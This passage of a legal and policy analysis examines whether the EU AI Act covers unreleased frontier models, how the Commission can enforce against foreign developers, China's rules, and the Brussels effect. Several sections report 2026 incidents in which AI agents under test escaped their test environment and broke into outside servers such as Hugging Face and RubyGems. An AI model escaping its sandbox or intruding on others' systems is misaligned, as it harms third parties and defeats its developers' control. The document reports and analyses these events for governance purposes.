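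The Act defines neither scientific research nor product research, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law. REACH limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Its definition of product research includes improving a production process, even at full scale. By analogy, training a small model to behave deceptively to see whether safety training removes the deception would be scientific research. Finding a way to use processors more efficiently in training the next commercial model would be product research, and so outside the exclusion.

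Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy with chemicals has obvious weaknesses. Some pure science is done on a huge scale. The paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, had about 3,000 authors. A new learning method may also begin as basic research and end up in every product the company sells. The EU's data-protection law is less helpful to his reading, because its preamble defines scientific research broadly, to include technological development and privately funded work. A developer would surely prefer that definition, but it would still have to show that it built the model for research alone, which is hard to do for a model it also plans to sell.

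Article 2(8) is the more serious obstacle. It excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that the exclusion ends at the first deployment, including deployment inside the company. On this view, a model that its developer has used for months in daily work no longer counts as under development. The argument works well for systems, but for models it again depends on Recital 97, because a model that never counts as placed on the market may remain under development indefinitely.

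There is also disagreement about which stages of development the exclusion covers. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, summarised an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis as placing both the main training run and later refinement outside the Act. His May 2026 chapter leaves open whether all or only some of these stages are excluded. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission still treats the duties as starting when the large training run begins. The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to address risks from a model's development, but a developer could reply that this refers to the further development of a model already on sale.

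### When a model under test gets out

The July incidents made this a practical dispute. A Commission official quoted by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

The text of the Act gives this view little support, though it sounds reasonable. The Act applies to a general-purpose model when a provider supplies it on the EU market, and breaking into a server does not supply the model to anyone. The official's view resembles the effects test from the Intel case, but the Act contains no such rule for models. The Commission would also have to show what the effect was. Soares describes Hugging Face as an American platform, and the Commission had to ask the two developers whether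 the breaches had affected organisations in the EU.

Some lawyers say the research exclusion puts testing out of the Act's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation and depends on events such as placing a model on the market. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's negotiators in Parliament, believes the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. But in listing those powers, he spoke of restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", and the dispute is over models that have not been placed on it.

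The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as Slaughter and May note. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world, but this exception was probably written for planned trials, not accidents. Article 3(57) defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of a *system* for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data.

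According to Soares, the Commission has said that OpenAI failed to submit a report, required under the Act, about an incident in May 2026 in which its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. This suggests that the Commission thinks the duty to report serious incidents covers tests that go wrong, though no court has confirmed that view.

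In December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its unnamed sources described a different legal theory. They acknowledged the exemptions for research but said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

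This theory is stronger than the official's because the Commission would not have to treat a break-in as a way of entering the market. It could argue that the companies had a duty to assess and reduce their models' risks, including the risk that agents would get out of a test, and that the break-in is evidence that they did so inadequately. Gori raises a similar issue about the EU's rules on liability for defective products, under which a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of a product against its will. He asks whether a developer need only say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one.

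The theory still requires a model that the Act covers. Soares reports that two OpenAI models powered the agent in the Hugging Face incident. If either was already on sale in the EU, Article 2(8) would no longer exempt the testing of that model, and the Commission would have a much easier case. For a model that OpenAI had never released, the Commission would have to rely on a planned release, a shared training run or one of the broader readings of "placing on the market".

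### One unreleased model in four situations

Suppose a company in California trains a model well above the EU AI Act's compute threshold and decides not to release it. On the *narrow reading*, the Act covers a general-purpose model only once the company supplies it to others in the EU, directly or inside a product. The *broad reading* combines Pistillo's arguments with the Commission's views.

| Situation | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
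|---|---|---|
| Only staff in the United States use it, for work unconnected with the EU | Not covered | Not covered |
| Staff in the company's Dublin office use it | System covered; model covered unless the work is purely internal and affects nobody's rights | System covered, usually with few duties; model not covered |
| Staff in the United States use it to improve a chatbot sold in the EU | Model covered if this work is essential to the chatbot | Chatbot and the model inside it covered; unreleased model not covered |
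| During a test, it enters the server of a firm in Munich | Covered once it affects the EU market | Not covered, because this is testing before release |

In the first situation, even the broad reading does not give the EU authority over the model, however capable it is or recklessly it was trained, because nothing connects it with the EU market. That could change if the company later decided to sell the model in Europe, since the Commission would then apply the lifecycle duties to the model's earlier history.

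If engineers in the Dublin office use the model to write code for a commercial product, then under the broad reading the company has all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. If they use it only to summarise meetings, the exception in Recital 97 probably applies. A company could avoid the question by denying its EU staff access to the model. This would be less convenient, but its research in California could continue unchanged.

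Denying access would not help in the third situation, because the chatbot is the connection with the EU. The dispute there is about the word "essential". The company could hardly call the unreleased model inessential if it designed the chatbot's training and wrote most of its code, but would have a good defence if the model only corrected a few errors. Supporters of the narrow reading would say that product law normally covers the car and not the robot that welded it. But a welding robot does not pass its own flaws on to the car in the way that an AI model may pass its flaws on to a model it helps train.

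Even under the narrow reading, German criminal law on computer intrusion and ordinary rules on damages may still apply to the company that built the model, because the harm occurred in Germany. But the Munich firm loses the protection that the AI Act might have given it when the company was deciding how to test the model safely.

### The same model under China's rules

The exclusion for non-public use in China's Interim Measures is clearer than the EU AI Act's rules on internal use, because it applies whether a company's purpose is science, product development or accounting. It has not prompted arguments like those over the Act's Recital 97.

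If the California company had an office in Shanghai instead of Dublin, its staff could use the model there without a filing under the Measures. If they used it to improve a chatbot for the Chinese public, the chatbot would need a filing, but the unreleased model still would not. Assessors would sample the chatbot's training data, including any text the unreleased model had written for it, but they would have no reason under the Measures to test the unreleased model itself. A break-in at a firm in Shanghai would fall under China's cybersecurity and criminal laws, not its rules on generative AI.

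The Chinese exclusion gives companies more certainty than the EU's text, but it leaves a larger gap. Alibaba or DeepSeek could use a far more capable model in-house than the one it had filed, and the filing system would not require the company to tell the regulator. The EU's text can at least be read to cover such a model. California's law SB 53 is more explicit than either, since it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

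### What a ruling would have to decide

A court would first have to decide whether a company can place a model on the EU market by supplying it to itself. If so, the court would have to define what link to the EU is required, such as running there, having users there or merely contributing to a product sold there. If not, it would have to decide what effect Recital 97 still has, and whether internal work that is essential to a product can bring a model within the Act when the articles do not say so.

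It would also have to settle when Article 2(8) stops protecting a developer. This could be at the first use by staff, at the first sale or, as the Commission official suggested, after an accident with effects in the EU. An exclusion that lasts until the first sale is hard to reconcile with the lifecycle duties, which begin with training.

The proceedings that Bloomberg described might not settle whether the Act covers a model that its developer never intends to sell. If one of the models involved was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could sensibly base its case on that model alone. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty sooner by explaining in its guidelines when AI research counts as "essential" to a product, although a developer could still dispute that explanation in court. EU legislators could remove the uncertainty by adding internal use to Article 2, since California's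 law already includes it.

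## What a regulator can do to a company based elsewhere

If a court ruled that the AI Act covered a California company's unreleased model, the European Commission would still have to make the company obey. The Act lets the Commission demand information, test a model, require changes to it, take it off the EU market and fine its provider. None of these powers lets officials enter a building in the United States. For all of them, the Commission depends on the company's cooperation or its wish to keep its European business.

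On its help site for the Act, the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues a "first tool of choice". In these talks, which began in 2025, officials ask providers how they assess and reduce systemic risks and press them to improve.

Someone other than the provider can also prompt a formal case. According to Mondaq, a company that builds its product on another company's model can complain to the AI Office about that model's provider. The scientific panel can send the office an alert. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channel could be important if a developer's test report is false, because one of its engineers may be the only person able to tell the office.

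### Demanding information

Article 91 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand the documentation that providers must keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. For the company in California, this could include training records, test results and risk assessments. The request must state its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

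The European Commission can fine a company for refusing to answer its questions, even if the company has met all its other duties. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, made this point in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and added that being based in the US does not put a developer outside the regulator's reach. She is right about the law's scope, but in practice the Commission cannot search the company's files in California, so it may never discover that an answer was incomplete.

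The Commission has stronger powers over finished AI systems than over models. Where the AI Office has exclusive authority over a system, it can inspect the provider's premises and interview people there, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power over models. Inspectors could therefore visit a developer's Dublin office to investigate its chatbot, but apparently not if they were investigating only the underlying model.

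The first requests caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer, because the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers and misleads the Commission. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel an answer. The AI Act now makes the same distinction for AI systems, but for models Article 91 has only one kind of request, and the provider or its EU representative "shall supply the information requested". Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, had also told the European Parliament that answering would become mandatory in August 2026.

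A model provider therefore has to answer the letter, whatever its title. A company facing a fine for staying silent would no doubt cite the title in its defence, and the Commission could avoid that argument by choosing a different title.

### Testing the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself when a provider's answers are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Office wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

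*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedural rules. The European Commission can ask for a programming interface, the source code, the model's weights or access to the infrastructure that hosts it, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, because a company that saw the test questions could adjust the model to pass.

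The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may rule out some of the best candidates, because developers often hire the few groups that know how to test frontier models.

A provider that refuses access risks the same fine as one that breaks its main duties. If it keeps refusing, the Commission can still buy an ordinary subscription and test the public version, with the provider's safeguards and monitoring in place. This would show how the product behaves, but not what the model can do without safeguards or what the company has in-house.

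### Requiring changes or withdrawal

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can tell a provider to meet its duties on documentation, copyright and representation. It can require the provider to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The condition on the second measure gives a developer a reason to delay testing. If the company in California withholds access, the Commission can fine it for the refusal but cannot complete the evaluation it needs before requiring specific safeguards. The Commission could also go straight to withdrawal, since the article does not require an evaluation for that, though a court would probably ask why such a drastic step was necessary.

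A provider can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and end the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to settlements in competition cases, where companies promise to change their conduct and the Commission makes no finding that they broke the law.

In an emergency, the Commission can act before it opens proceedings. When there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the implementing regulation allows *interim measures*, which are temporary orders based on an initial view that the provider has broken the rules. These orders can keep a model off the market, so the EU can in principle stop a launch even though it has no system for approving models before release.

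The legal basis for interim measures is open to challenge. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention them, and the Commission introduced them through a regulation that was supposed to set out procedures. A company whose launch was blocked this way could argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

If the company obeys a withdrawal order, it can cut off its European customers within hours and keep serving everyone else from Texas. If it refuses, the Commission cannot shut off the service itself and would need help from companies inside the EU, such as data centres, app stores or business customers. Recalling an open-weight model would achieve even less, because the downloaded copies would stay in use.

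### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the ceiling:

maximum fine = the higher of €15 million and 3% of worldwide annual turnover

Three percent of turnover is more than the fixed €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 million | €1.5 million | €15 million | 30% |
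| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

In theory, the smallest company faces the largest penalty relative to its size, although the Commission must keep every fine proportionate. €600 million is about 11 days of sales for the largest company. According to Lawfare, 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would be more than €9 billion.

Turnover means worldwide sales during "the preceding financial year", but Article 101 does not specify which event the year has to precede. In competition law, a similar phrase normally means the last full year before the Commission's decision to impose the fine. If the same reading applies here, the maximum fine for a fast-growing company increases the longer the decision takes. A developer with sales of €20 billion in the year of the breach and €40 billion in the year before the decision would face a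 maximum of €1.2 billion.

Under Article 101, companies that ignore a request for information or deny access to a model face the same 3 per cent ceiling on fines as companies that breach the main duties. Lawfare gives a lower ceiling for these refusals, 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but the official text does not support it.

To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice. Before it decides, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

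The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission's power to fine a company for conduct in July 2026 would therefore expire in 2031 at the earliest.

The natural tool against a company that keeps refusing is a *periodic penalty payment*, which grows every day until the company complies. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for calculating amounts, but it expressly empowers the Commission to impose only fines. This looks like a drafting error, and it would favour a company that holds out.

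### Collecting from a company with nothing in Europe

Courts in the EU's member states enforce the Commission's fines. They can seize money in a company's European bank accounts, for example, or payments that European customers owe it. American courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments, so a fine is hard to collect if all the company's money is in the United States.

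In 2022, the Italian, Greek and French data-protection authorities each fined Clearview AI €20 million for unlawfully processing Europeans' photographs. Clearview is an American company that copied billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells a facial-recognition service to police forces. The French authority also ordered it to delete the data of people in France or face a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. In 2023, the authority demanded another €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024.

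These fines total about €96 million, and Clearview appears to have paid none of it. The company replied to the Dutch decision that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, and called the decision unenforceable. The authorities had a strong case that EU data-protection law applied to Clearview, because it covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, but they had no assets to seize.

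The Dutch authority has since said it would examine whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. The managers would be at risk if they travelled to Europe, just as the French officer in the *Lotus* case came within Turkey's power by going ashore there.

Unlike Clearview, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices and many paying customers in Europe, and they would lose far more by leaving than by paying most fines. A developer in Hangzhou that publishes its model's weights and earns nothing in Europe is more like Clearview.

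Regulators can sometimes act through another company that has European assets. In June 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner found that DeepSeek's app was unlawfully sending users' data to China. DeepSeek had ignored her request to stop the transfers or withdraw the app, so she reported it to Apple and Google as illegal content and left them to decide whether to remove it from their German stores. Removal can make an app harder to get, but it does not affect copies of the model's weights.

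### The record from August to December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after acquiring them, by requesting information from AI companies. Mätzler, whose firm handles such requests for clients, gives that date. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, so Mondaq's date of 29 August for the first ones cannot be right. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) places on that weekend.

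More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Mondaq, developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about safety, security, outside testing and post-release monitoring. A second set of questions went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. Most recipients were therefore probably answering questions about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk.

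The Commission declined to name the companies. A spokesman said that the letters were only requests for information and that dialogue with all the companies continued, according to TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions on Friday 6 November about the summer's break-ins by AI agents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*). Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Commission approached the two companies in October. Both dates could be right if the Commission made contact in October and sent further questions in November, but only the November date comes from a named official.

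The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. According to a news report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Replies arrived on 24 November, if KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) is correct.

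Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, or possibly in January. These could lead to a fine, but the Commission would first have to send its preliminary findings and hear the companies. By early December it had not announced any proceedings or fines under these rules, or publicly ordered a provider to withdraw a model.

Four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator. EU competition cases often take years, and if AI cases take as long, the Commission may well rule on models that their developers have already replaced.

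### Staff, expertise and access

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff in July 2026. That is about one person for each company that received a request in August. These officials have to assess the work of developers that employ thousands of people, largely from documents the developers wrote.

The Commission says on its help site that the structures and skills needed for enforcement are already in place. Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit can also call on the EU's cybersecurity agency,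 ENISA, and on the scientific panel.

A small team with good outside experts can test a model well if it has access, but this does not address the concern about verification. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for example on how much compute a company has used.

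Virkkunen's account in Lisbon supports this concern. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In that case, even an honest company would give the Commission an incomplete answer, and threatening fines would not improve it much.

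The EU's efforts to test Anthropic's Mythos models show how slow voluntary access can be. Anthropic previewed the first Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners. After lobbying from the EU, it offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that months of negotiation followed over what kind of access the agency would get, and that the White House complicated the talks by restricting foreign access to the model. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. A newer version, Mythos 5.1, already existed by then, but ENISA did not get access to it.

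OpenAI was much quicker to provide access. ENISA received GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch, according to Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra*. The difference suggests that access depended more on the company and the US government than on EU law.

ENISA's tests do not seem to have been a use of the AI Act's powers over models with systemic risk, though Punto Informatico presents them as one of the first. The Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, not a formal demand, and ENISA is a separate agency from the AI Office. The Commission had been able to demand access since 2 August, which may have encouraged cooperation. That power has not yet been tested on a model that the American government does not want to leave the country.

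### What China can do

China's internet regulator, the CAC, can have a foreign service blocked without the provider's cooperation, but the European Commission has no comparable system. Blocking keeps the service out of the Chinese market, but it gives the CAC no information about the model and no influence over how the developer builds it.

For companies inside China, the Interim Measures rely mostly on penalties in older laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those laws provide no penalty, officials can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. If the company refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The personal-information law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover, a higher percentage than the AI Act's 3 per cent for providers of general-purpose models.

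The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can severely penalize a firm whose business is in China, as it did with Didi, a Chinese ride-hailing company. In July 2021, days after Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app. A year later, it fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws. Didi could not register new users again until January 2023. The case concerned data, not AI, but the CAC has the same powers over AI services.

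The CAC also works through app stores run by foreign companies. Shortly before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, Apple, which had a very large business in China to lose, removed about 100 AI apps from its store there and told developers that they needed a licence. Many of those apps relied on models from OpenAI, which had no business in China.

Much of the enforcement consists of campaigns against many small offenders. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and the removal of about 960,000 pieces of content. According to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), enforcement intensified in 2026, mainly because of the rules on labelling AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

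In the same year, Chinese officials were dealing with what AI products publish, while the Commission was asking how agents had escaped from a test. China has taken far more enforcement action, but most of it concerns content, labels and missing filings. Those are easier to check from outside than a model's dangerous capabilities, because an official can open the app and look.

### Pressure from Washington

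The American government can penalise the EU for enforcing its rules against an American company, even when the company has no good defence. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google about $1 billion under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large online platforms. President Trump responded by threatening the EU with "substantial" tariffs, according to The Next Web.

Such threats work because the tariffs would hurt people who don't benefit from the fine. The EU exports goods worth roughly €500 billion a year to the United States. If trade stayed the same, a tariff increase of one percentage point would add about €5 billion a year in duties, more than eight times the maximum fine for a developer with €20 billion in sales. American importers would pay the duties, but German carmakers and French winemakers would lose sales and complain to their own governments.

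The United States can also apply pressure without tariffs. In December 2025 the US trade office named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in retaliation for EU rules on technology. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former Commissioner who had overseen the drafting of the AI Act, from entering the country. The risk of a personal entry ban may worry an official in Brussels more than a dispute over car exports.

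Some evidence suggests that pressure has affected the timing of EU decisions. In September 2025 the Commission held back a fine against Google over online advertising while it waited for the United States to lower tariffs on European cars. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later, and Trump threatened a trade investigation in response.

An effect on the AI Act is harder to find. The Commission began enforcing the rules on models on schedule in August 2026, days after the tariff threat, and American companies were among the first it sent questions to. The EU has relaxed other parts of the Act, but it gave competitiveness as the reason, and European companies had asked for the same changes. The Commission could still respond to pressure by not opening a case, or by accepting commitments instead of imposing a fine, and outsiders would probably never learn why.

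Bloomberg noted that proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions with Washington. Its sources did not explain why the decision might slip from December to January. Trade could be the reason, or the Commission may need more than a few weeks to read the companies' replies.

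## How companies respond: comply everywhere, comply locally, stay out or release the weights

A developer that faces the EU's rules can follow them worldwide, follow them only in the EU, or keep its model out of the EU. It can also publish the model's weights, and then it no longer controls where the model goes. If a company in California changes its model for every customer because of an EU rule, a bank in Brazil gets the changed model too, although Brazil passed no law requiring the change.

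Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls this spread of EU standards the *Brussels effect*. The effect is *de facto* when companies choose to sell their EU-compliant product elsewhere, and *de jure* when other governments adopt similar laws. The de facto effect matters more here because it needs no decision by any government outside the EU.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford argues that EU rules spread through companies only if five conditions hold.

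1. The EU market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave it.
2. The EU has the regulatory capacity, meaning the expertise and the sanctions, to enforce its rules.
3. Its standards are stricter than those elsewhere. Otherwise a company that meets them changes nothing for its other customers.
4. The targets of the rules cannot move away. An investment fund can shift its business to Singapore to avoid a tax, but a toymaker cannot shift Europe's children there.
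5. Companies cannot easily split the product by region, so one version for everyone is cheaper than two.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of this theory to the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act. They widened the fourth condition to cover demand, asking how many customers would leave if compliance made a product more expensive or worse. They tentatively predicted a de facto effect for parts of the Act, especially for high-risk systems from large American companies. Although the proposal did not yet impose duties on general-purpose models, they thought these models might be affected, because developers would want the products that other companies built on them to meet EU requirements by default.

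### How well frontier models fit the theory

Developers that sell subscriptions on a large scale have good reason to want European customers. OpenAI, for example, said in December 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026).

Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast looks too optimistic about regulatory capacity. They rated the EU highly, and the Commission did obtain strong legal powers, but the AI Office has only a small unit to evaluate frontier models.

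The EU's standards are also less unusual than they were. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compares state and international laws on frontier AI and finds that they increasingly share a baseline of a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to prevent catastrophe. Nearly all also require companies to protect model weights. A developer that writes a safety framework for California has done much of what the EU requires, and an outsider can't easily tell which law prompted the framework. The developer may have written it without either law in mind, since Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act.

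For a while it seemed that the EU might relax its standards. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first EU leader to call for a pause in the AI Act, and that a Czech deputy minister argued that companies needed breathing space. The amendments of July 2026 left the duties on models unchanged, so this condition still holds for them, though more weakly than in 2022.

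Whether a company can avoid a country's rules by moving depends on what it does with the model. Moving its head office or data centres does not help if it wants to sell in the EU, because the sale triggers the duties. Internal use is much easier to move, since a company can keep an unreleased model away from its European staff.

The last condition, on splitting the product, is the hardest to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung explain that companies are more likely to sell one version when two versions would require "early forking", a change to something fundamental at the start of development. Training runs are so expensive that developers are unlikely to train a second frontier model just for Europe, but they can adapt the software around a model for each country within days. EU rules may therefore spread when complying means changing the model itself, but not when changing the software is enough.

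### Which duties stay in Europe and which follow the model

| Duty | Can the company limit it to Europe? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering forbidden answers | Yes | The filter runs on the company's servers and can depend on the user's location |
| Labelling AI-generated content | Yes | The company can add or omit the label by country |
| Changing or removing a feature | Yes | The company can switch it off by country |
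| Not training on Europeans' personal data | Largely | The company can keep using everyone else's data |
| Respecting copyright opt-outs in training | Not for a single model | The training data shapes the weights that all customers use |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | No | The results describe the same model everywhere |
| Keeping training records | No | There is one training run to record |
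| Securing the weights | No | A thief needs only one copy |

Companies might choose to follow a few of the regional requirements elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung saw a modest chance that companies would keep labels on AI-generated content outside Europe, because removing the labels could look dishonest.

Complying with a duty about training data can have both global and local effects. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after the Irish data-protection regulator took it to court. Grok users worldwide get a model trained without those posts, but only Europeans gained any privacy, since X could keep using posts from other countries, such as Brazil.

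Copyright measures taken during training affect a model's users in every country. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of TildeOpen, a model for European languages, followed the Code of Practice by removing pages from blacklisted websites. They also trained the model on each document at most 2.5 times, to make it less likely to memorise the text. Because these choices shaped the weights, a user in Brazil gets the same model as one in Riga. But the developers did not collect the web pages themselves, and relied on the institutions that compiled the data sets to have respected authors' opt-outs. A regulator would find it hard to check whether they had.

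A company can limit its response to an evaluation to one region, even though the results apply to the model everywhere. Suppose tests show that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks. The company could retrain it, which would change it for everyone, or block such requests only from European accounts. Blocking them only in Europe would be cheaper but nearly useless, because an attacker in Brazil could still use the model against a hospital in Munich. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks to the EU wherever the attacker is. For the gravest risks, a company can hardly comply by changing its service only in Europe, which is the best argument for expecting a Brussels effect from the rules on models.

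So far there is little direct evidence that the EU's AI Act has influenced companies globally. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that providers of language models still follow the terminology of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, in their privacy policies. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. The paper cites a legal commentary that calls the Act's supposed global influence a "Brussels Mirage". That conclusion seems premature, because the duties for models had applied for only about three months when the paper appeared, and a privacy policy is an odd place to look for evidence of compliance with a duty to test for dangerous capabilities.

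### Whether it pays to leave

Suppose a developer has worldwide turnover of €20 billion, earns 15 per cent of it in the EU, and keeps 30 per cent of those sales as profit. Compliance costs it €50 million a year. It faces a 20 per cent chance of the maximum fine, which is €600 million for a company of this size.

profit from the EU = €20 billion × 15% × 30% = €0.9 billion

expected fine = 20% × €0.6 billion = €0.12 billion

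gain from staying = €0.9 billion − €0.05 billion − €0.12 billion = €0.73 billion

Staying clearly pays. It would pay even if the fine were certain, since the company would still keep €0.25 billion.

On the same figures, complying is usually better for a company than staying in the market and ignoring the rules. Ignoring them saves €50 million, which is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a €600 million fine by less than about 8 percentage points. A company that expects the Commission to notice is therefore better off complying.

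If the other figures stay the same, leaving becomes the better choice for the company once the EU's share of its turnover falls below about 2.8 per cent, or its profit margin on EU sales falls below about 5.7 per cent. That margin subtracts the cost of serving European customers but not the cost of training, which the company has to pay either way. A developer can therefore lose money overall, as many do, and still earn a margin on its EU sales.

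Leaving would become more profitable than staying only if compliance costs rose from €50 million to more than €780 million, which is conceivable. Siegmann and Anderljung cite the Commission's estimate that the original proposal would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system. The Commission called this a theoretical maximum, and the estimate did not concern general-purpose models. But if a developer spent €10 billion a year on development and compliance added 8 per cent, it would pay an extra €800 million, and leaving would be slightly more profitable.

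A rule that made the model worse for everyone could have the same result. The company in the example makes a profit of €5.1 billion outside the EU if its margin is the same there. If an EU rule forced it to sell a worse model worldwide and it lost 15 per cent of that profit to rivals, the loss of €765 million would exceed the gain from staying in Europe. The company would then try hard to build a separate European version, and leave if it could not.

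The calculation assumes that a company leaving Europe loses all its European profit, but if computing capacity is short, it can sell the capacity it frees up to customers elsewhere. If it recovered 90 per cent of the profit, leaving would cost only €90 million and save €170 million. *OpenAI pauses $200 ChatGPT Pro sign-ups as Astra demand strains its systems* (Constantin, 2026) describes such a shortage in September 2026. Because shortages end, they are a better reason to serve Europe late than to abandon it.

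However, companies rarely have to choose between selling all their products in Europe and selling none. If a new assistant would earn €40 million a year in the EU but cost €60 million to adapt to EU law, the company can withhold it and keep selling everything else. The evidence from recent years points much more to companies withholding individual products than to companies leaving the EU altogether.

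### What companies have delayed or withheld

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, provides the most systematic count of release delays in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. The centre collected 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, compared their release dates in the United States, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

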